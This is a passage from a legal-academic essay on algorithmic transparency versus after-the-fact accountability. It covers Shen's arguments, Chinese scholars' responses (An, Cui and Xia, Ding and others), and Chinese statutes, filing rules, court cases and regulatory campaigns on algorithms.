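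If courts trace every such harm to the company and make it pay, testing saves the company the full 0.8 million. It will test without a regulator telling it to, just as Shen would hope. But if courts trace only half of these harms, testing saves the company just 0.4 million, which is less than the test costs. In general, if courts trace a share *s* of the harms, the company has a financial reason to test only when

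*s* × 0.8 million > 0.5 million,

which means that *s* must be above 62.5%.

Suppose that better records and some disclosure raise the share from 50% to 70%. Testing then saves the company 0.56 million in damages, which is more than the 0.5 million it costs. The records benefit society overall if they cost less than the 0.3 million that testing gains. But the company still has no reason to keep them voluntarily. Without them, it skips the test and expects to pay 0.5 million a year in damages. With them, it spends 0.5 million on testing and expects to pay 0.14 million in damages as well. The law would therefore have to require the records before any harm occurs.

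Courts could instead double the damages to make up for the half of cases they miss, but that only works if the company can pay. A company worth 50 million yuan can't lose more than 50 million, so even if courts trace every harm, testing saves it only 0.4 million. Better records and higher damages won't change its decision, but a direct duty to test could.

Accountability, at least for harms that are hard to trace, therefore depends on some of the information Shen hopes it can replace. This does not support a general duty to publish source code, since the records could stay confidential until a court or regulator needs them.

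### What has to happen in advance

Shen finds further support in the seven principles that the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) published in 2017. Shen classes all of them as broadly ex post except data provenance and part of awareness, and concludes that computer scientists, who understand the technology best, prefer to regulate after the fact. To assess this classification, it helps to ask when someone has to do the work each principle requires.

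| Principle | What it asks for | When the work happens |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Disclose possible bias and harm | Before and during use |
| Access and redress | Let people question decisions and seek remedies | After a decision |
| Accountability | Answer for results, even unexplained ones | After a decision |
| Explanation | Explain the procedure and particular decisions | After a decision, if the system's design allows it |
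| Data provenance | Describe the source of the training data and its possible biases | Before use |
| Auditability | Record models, data and decisions | Before and during use |
| Validation and testing | Test models, document the results and check regularly for discrimination | Before and during use |

Of the principles in the ACM's *Statement on Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability*, only "access and redress" and "accountability" fit easily with Shen's case for accountability after the harm. An audit may also take place after the harm, but it depends on records kept beforehand. The statement's title includes both transparency and accountability, which suggests that the ACM didn't want to choose between them.

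Kroll and colleagues, on whom Shen relies heavily, don't make that choice either. They say they don't advocate any particular system of liability. In summarizing their article, they propose that design changes should supplement transparency and make it more effective, starting with deciding early which facts a reviewer will need to establish.

Shen would reply that liability gives companies a reason to do this work. Some evidence supports this. Kroll and colleagues report that companies have increasingly adopted mathematical proofs of how their software behaves, especially where safety or security is critical or the law imposes strong liability. Shen credits lawsuits under an American children's privacy law with improving software that protects children online. But a company that responds to liability by keeping records and testing its product is still taking measures in advance.

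### How an airport could prove it followed a secret rule

Airport screening shows how such measures can help with the doubt that Shen thinks disclosure can't resolve. An airport can't publish its full rule for choosing whom to search, because terrorists could use it. If the rule involves chance, even publishing it wouldn't prove much, since almost any choice could have been random. An official could rerun the program until it picked the person they wanted to search.

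One solution is a cryptographic commitment, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. A computer calculates a short code from a document and a secret key. The code reveals nothing about the document, and in practice nobody can find a different document and key that match it. Kroll and colleagues explain the method for government agencies in general, and insist that nobody with an interest in the result may control any random inputs. An airport could apply it as follows.

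1. Each morning the airport fixes its rule. For example, it might search 2% of travellers at random, but 10% on certain routes. It also chooses a secret number, and then publishes a commitment to both.
2. An independent body draws a second number in public.
3. For each traveller, the program combines the two numbers with the traveller's booking number to produce a result from 0 to 99. It selects travellers whose result is below 2, or below 10 on the listed routes.
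4. If a traveller complains, the airport privately gives a judge the rule, the secret number and the key. The judge checks that they match the published code and then repeats the calculation for that traveller.

Travellers can't predict who will be searched, because they don't know the secret number. The airport can't manipulate the result, because it fixed its own number before the public draw. If the airport changes the rule later, the new rule won't match the code. Travellers still have to trust the judge, but a zero-knowledge proof, a more advanced technique, could let them check that the program followed the committed rule without learning the rule itself.

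Shen calls this kind of interference a blind spot of all advance regulation. Yet a judge can detect the interference later because the airport has to make its commitment in advance. Shen lists this technique in a footnote, among the technical measures that should come before accountability, but sets those measures aside as not the article's main subject.

The method has limits. The airport could lose the key or refuse to hand it over, so the law would need to penalize either failure. A guard could also search someone the program never selected, which a judge could discover only by comparing the program's choices with a reliable record of actual searches.

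A commitment also can't show that the rule is fair. If members of one ethnic group mostly travel on the listed routes, the airport will search them more often even if it follows its rule perfectly. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, argues against Kroll and colleagues that technical tools alone can't prevent discrimination, because its causes often lie in society and not in the code. To find discrimination, somebody has to compare how the airport treats different groups.

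Kroll and colleagues worry that American law may make it hard to correct discrimination at that stage. They cite *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 case in which New Haven threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion test because white candidates had done much better than black candidates. The Supreme Court held that this was unlawful discrimination, though it accepted that an employer may consider fairness when designing a test. Kroll and colleagues conclude that it is safer to design against discrimination from the start. Kim thinks the law leaves room for audits that detect and correct bias, but such audits would still depend on the airport having recorded whom it searched.

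## How Chinese scholars and Chinese law have responded

An Jincheng, a lecturer at Shen's university, cites Shen's article for the claims that transparency does very little and that the law doesn't need it because other mechanisms can replace it. The first claim overstates Shen's view, which leaves transparency a supporting role. The second represents Shen's view fairly, and An takes it seriously. Anyone who values transparency only as a tool should be ready to drop it when another tool does the same job.

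An says transparency has instrumental value because it supplies evidence of wrongdoing and helps engineers improve a system. But An argues that transparency also has intrinsic value, which comes from the process of being open rather than from what is revealed. In this view, transparency affects how people think and how much companies fear for their reputations, and so protects freedom and dignity fairly directly, without first going through a court or a liability rule. If that is right, even accountability that works well can't replace transparency.

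### Dignity, choice and trust

An describes how transparency benefits the people an algorithm affects. It lets them respond to the algorithm. People develop by learning how others judge them and adjusting, and a borrower who never finds out why a bank's program refused a loan can't do this. People also want reasons for their own sake. An mentions the film *The Story of Qiu Ju*, whose heroine goes from one official to the next seeking an explanation for a wrong done to her family.

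The second benefit is rational choice. An quotes the German Constitutional Court's 1983 census judgment, which held that people who can't find out the relevant background are much less free when they decide. Shopping platforms, for example, may use customers' habits to offer them goods they don't need and credit they can't repay. An goes too far in also claiming that targeted advertising left most voters in the Brexit referendum without a real understanding of their choice. The fact that a campaign sent a billion advertisements doesn't show that they had this effect.

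The third is trust. People who know nothing about algorithms tend to fear or worship them, and An thinks only understanding can produce healthier trust.

An's definition doesn't settle whether these values belong to openness itself or are more of its useful effects, because it only separates effects that depend on other institutions from effects that don't. Philosophers usually call something intrinsically valuable if it is worth having even when it leads to nothing further. By that stricter standard, rational choice is an effect of transparency. A consumer group that tested shopping platforms and published warnings could protect customers just as well.

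Trust is also an effect, but not always a good one. In *The Legal Nature of Algorithmic Trust* (算法信任的法律性质), Huang Weiwen (2025) points out that a company can create a feeling of trust by deceiving people or deleting bad news, so the law should aim for trust that people have good reason to give, rather than the feeling itself. Huang adds that such trust doesn't require complete knowledge, because trusting always involves some uncertainty. Users need grounds for believing that a system can do what they want and is meant to do it. They should have a simple way to check this themselves, but where that is too difficult or expensive, they can rely on expert access, public audits and track records instead. Part of what An wants from transparency can therefore be achieved by other means.

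Giving people reasons protects their dignity in a way no other tool can, because it is part of treating them with respect. Suppose a lender's program is perfectly fair, and an auditor whom everyone rightly trusts has confirmed this. If the lender refuses an applicant without saying why, the applicant has suffered no discrimination and has nothing to sue for, yet many people would feel that the lender owed the applicant an answer. That feeling is strong for loans and prison sentences and very weak for song recommendations.

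This is the best part of An's reply, but it doesn't defend what Shen mainly criticizes. It supports a duty to explain a decision to the person it affects. That duty usually arises after the decision, and Shen counted this kind of explanation as regulation after the fact. An agrees that publishing source code does almost nothing for dignity.

### The Meituan case

An also argues that the companies that control algorithms should feel watched. Jeremy Bentham designed a prison in which inmates could never tell whether a guard was watching and would therefore behave as if one were. An wants to reverse this arrangement so that whoever controls an algorithm is the one under watch. An reasons that the owners of a program can feel shame, even though the program can't, and that they worry about their reputation even when no law makes them liable.

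The main example is the delivery company Meituan. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* reported that delivery platforms kept cutting the time they allowed riders. The limit for a three-kilometre delivery had fallen from an hour in 2016 to 38 minutes in 2018, and riders were speeding and running red lights to meet it. Although liability would have been hard to establish, Meituan disclosed and improved its algorithm to protect its image. An concludes that openness can restrain a company when accountability has failed.

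The reporters had already hurt Meituan before it disclosed anything. They learned what the algorithm did by talking to riders, much as Shen advises lawyers to study a technology's effects. Then, in July 2021, seven government agencies told food platforms not to judge riders by the strictest times an algorithm could produce. Meituan did not publish how it estimated delivery times until that September, when it explained that it calculated four estimates and gave the rider the longest.

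An also credits public concern for Facebook's decision to switch off face recognition in November 2021. That decision came nine months after an American judge approved a 650 million dollar settlement in a lawsuit over the feature. Publicity mattered in both cases, but it worked alongside regulators or courts. The cases show that companies fear more than liability, but not that a legal duty of disclosure would have frightened them on its own.

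### Three tiers of rules

An uses the two kinds of value to determine how strict each rule should be. Where transparency is only a tool, it should give way more easily to trade secrets and other interests. Where it has intrinsic value, the law should require it, unless technical differences between models make a uniform rule impractical.

The lowest tier consists of flexible rules, which a company may ignore if it explains why. British company law has used this method since the Cadbury Code of 1992. Under An's proposal, a company would have to choose an easily understood model over a black box or explain why it didn't. An also puts publishing source code in this tier, and so is close to Shen on that point.

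Neutral rules are strict about procedure but lenient about content. An models them on a shareholder's right to inspect a company's accounts. The company has to answer within 15 days and give reasons if it refuses, and a court can settle the dispute. An proposes the same procedure for explanations of automated decisions. If asked, a company would have to say who runs the algorithm and what effect it has. It would generally also have to tell people why they got a particular result and what they could change to get a different one. It could refuse to describe the whole model if it gave a good reason. An also puts filing with the state, impact assessments and audits in this tier.

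The only rigid duty in An's scheme is to tell people that an algorithm is making the decision. Companies could not use technical difficulty as an excuse, because this duty requires no technical explanation. If a government agency did not disclose that it had used an algorithm, the person affected could have the decision cancelled. A business that failed to warn customers about an algorithm's dangers would face product liability without proof of fault, and punitive damages if it knew of the dangers. An's strictest transparency rule therefore relies on the kind of liability Shen favours.

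The scheme is practical, but the theory behind it doesn't quite fit. An says audits and filing mainly serve intrinsic value, but an audit report that only a regulator reads does little for a rejected borrower's dignity. The report is mostly evidence, which An classes as a replaceable benefit that deserves a weaker rule. Yet courts often can't trace harm without records, so evidence can be impossible to replace too.

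### Other scholars

Several Chinese writers reached conclusions like Shen's at about the same time, though this doesn't show that Shen influenced them. In *The Causes, Risks and Governance of Algorithmic "Black Boxes"* (算法"黑箱"的成因、风险及其治理), Tan Jiusheng and Fan Xiaoyun (2020) warn that full disclosure would leave the public with a heap of useless data. They prefer "meaningful" transparency, which would require companies to publish a readable description of an algorithm, with exceptions for state and trade secrets. They largely follow Xu on what the description should contain, and don't cite Shen.

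Tan and Fan also point out something Shen doesn't discuss, which is that governments often buy their algorithms from private companies and then understand them hardly better than the public does. Tan and Fan cite American research by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who found that government bodies held few records of how contractors had built and tested such systems. An agency that knows so little about its algorithm can't easily hold the supplier to account, whatever the law says about liability.

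Ding Xiaodong published an influential Chinese article on regulating algorithms in 2020. Its English version, *On the Legal Regulation of Algorithms* (Ding 2022), lists four problems with disclosure, all of which Shen had raised: it may be technically impossible, it may be meaningless, it may let users game the system, and it may infringe intellectual property. But Ding finds comparable faults in giving individuals rights over their data and in rules against discrimination. Ding proposes fitting the rules, including those on disclosure, to who uses an algorithm, on whom and in what field. Both scholars favour accountable algorithms, but Shen is more willing to rank one general method above another.

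In footnotes, An cites Wang Qinghua and Su Yu, who both wrote about algorithm regulation in 2020, for opposing views of transparency. An cites Wang as someone who considers it very important, and Su as someone who treats it as a tool and then doubts that it is needed once substitutes appear. In 2023, Su defended people's right to meaningful notice and a hearing when the government automates its decisions, so Su can't have been hostile to openness in general.

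Shen's direct influence is clearest in Cui Dong and Xia Yupei's *Research on Dilemma and Regulation Path of Algorithm Transparency* (算法透明的困境及规制路径研究, 2024). Cui and Xia cite Shen's breathalyser example and find some truth in it. Their conclusion repeats, almost word for word, Shen's remark that transparency is not an end in itself but a step towards understanding an algorithm. But they reverse Shen's order of priority, arguing that transparency is the precondition for every other kind of regulation, including accountability, because regulators have to identify a risk before they can choose a remedy.

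Cui and Xia also doubt that lawsuits deter companies enough. Most victims never learn that an algorithm has harmed them, and those who do rarely think a lawsuit worth the trouble. In *Dehoyos v. Allstate*, an American case about an insurer's credit scores, the plaintiffs said the scoring had disadvantaged about five million black and Hispanic customers. The parties took years to reach a settlement, which included allowing the plaintiffs' expert to criticise and improve future versions of the model. A regulator can act before anyone complains and make one rule for a whole industry. Cui and Xia admit that regulators cost public money, may interfere too much and can't compensate individuals, so they would keep private lawsuits for particular injuries.

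Cui and Xia would require the most disclosure from government bodies, less from companies with a large market share, and none from small firms. Ordinary users would be told an algorithm's purpose, basic logic and main factors, while regulators could demand its formulas and exact weights. In courts and hospitals, the law might require a less accurate model if people could understand it better. In response to Shen's point about disclosure that obfuscates, Cui and Xia propose punishing it, as securities law punishes misleading statements to investors.

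Recent work on government algorithms puts more weight on duties that apply before a system is used. Zhang Qingbo (2025), in *Rule-of-Law Risks in Digitally Empowered Government Regulation and Responses to Them* (数字赋能政府监管的法治风险及其因应), agrees with Shen that most people couldn't understand published code, but still wants agencies to disclose and explain their algorithms and keep records for audit. Zhang also wants agencies to assess a system before adopting it, publish a list of the decisions they automate, and never let a program order someone's detention. The case for openness is stronger for government than for business, because citizens can't switch governments the way customers can switch companies.

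Both An and Cui and Xia rely only on the 2019 article for Shen's position, and neither mentions any later statement by Shen on transparency or AI regulation.

### What the statutes and rules require

Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, requires anyone who uses personal information for automated decisions to ensure that the decisions are transparent and the results fair. People can demand an explanation of a decision that significantly affects their rights, and can refuse such a decision if a program alone made it. The article conflicts with Shen's advice less than it first seems to, because it doesn't define transparency or require companies to publish source code. An calls it too general to answer the important questions.

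Other parts of the same law combine the two approaches Shen contrasts. Article 55 requires an impact assessment before a company starts making automated decisions about people, and the company must keep the report for at least three years. If harm occurs, Article 69 makes the company liable unless it can prove it wasn't at fault. This helps victims who can't see inside the system, though they still have to discover the harm and connect it to the company.

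The rules on recommendation algorithms, which took effect in March 2022, cover services such as news feeds, search and the dispatch of delivery riders. According to An, the draft rules and a September 2021 policy document made transparency compulsory, but Article 12 of the final text only "encourages" providers to make their rules for ranking and selecting content more transparent. An takes this as a sign that the drafters were unsure how binding such a duty should be.

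That one word is easy to overinterpret, because Article 16 of the final text still requires providers to tell users when a recommendation algorithm is in use and to publish its basic principles, purpose and main operating mechanism. The drafters dropped a broad duty to make systems more transparent and kept a narrower duty to describe them. This fits Shen's criticism of technical disclosure quite well, but it doesn't show that the drafters had read Shen. Objections from the companies would explain the change just as easily.

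The rules also created a state filing system for algorithms that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. Providers submit the type of algorithm, a self-assessment and a description for the public. An registered an account in December 2022 and found that the form required the provider's identity and basic facts about the algorithm, but made details of the model and its training data optional. Cui and Xia complain that officials check only whether the paperwork is in order and so may learn little that matters. They want officials to review the substance of filings, and providers to file again whenever an algorithm changes significantly.

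Filing is nevertheless required whether or not anyone has suffered harm, and later rules have added similar duties. Since August 2023, providers of generative AI have had to explain their training data and how their algorithms work to inspectors on request. Since May 2025, companies that hold personal information on more than ten million people have had to audit their compliance at least every two years, including their automated decisions. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 calls for better monitoring of AI risks but does not cover disclosure. Chinese law has largely followed Shen on source code, but not on the preference for regulating after the fact.

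### Courts and regulators

Cui and Xia write that legislators enact the right to an explanation, which Chinese lawyers took from European debates, but nobody uses it. The better-known Chinese rulings on algorithms do rest on other law. In July 2021, before Article 24 existed, a court in Shaoxing ruled against the travel company Ctrip, which had charged a customer 2,889 yuan for a hotel room with a listed price of 1,377.63 yuan. The court treated this as consumer fraud and awarded three times the difference. It didn't need to examine Ctrip's algorithm, because the customer had seen the real price at the hotel. The case strongly supports Shen's argument, but few victims of an algorithm get to see the price they should have paid.

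The Beijing Internet Court publicised a harder case in September 2025. A platform's software had flagged a user's post as AI-generated, and the platform hid the post and suspended the account. The user had typed the text straight into the site, so had no drafts to show. The court held that the platform, which controlled the software, owed the user a reasonable explanation of the result. The platform hadn't given one, so the court ordered it to withdraw the penalty. The dispute was about a contract, but the ruling does what An hopes a right to an explanation will do. It also follows Shen's order of events, since the demand for reasons came after the decision, and nobody had to publish any code.

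Regulators have been more willing to require disclosure in advance. From November 2024 to February 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies ran a campaign against common abuses of algorithms, including addictive feeds, rigged lists of trending topics and higher prices for loyal customers. They told platforms to publish the principles behind their trending lists. Delivery companies had to publish detailed rules for estimating delivery times, calculating fees and planning routes, and give riders a way to appeal. Three years earlier, under pressure from the press and the government, Meituan had published its method for estimating delivery times. The agencies now demanded the same of the whole industry, in a form that riders could use.
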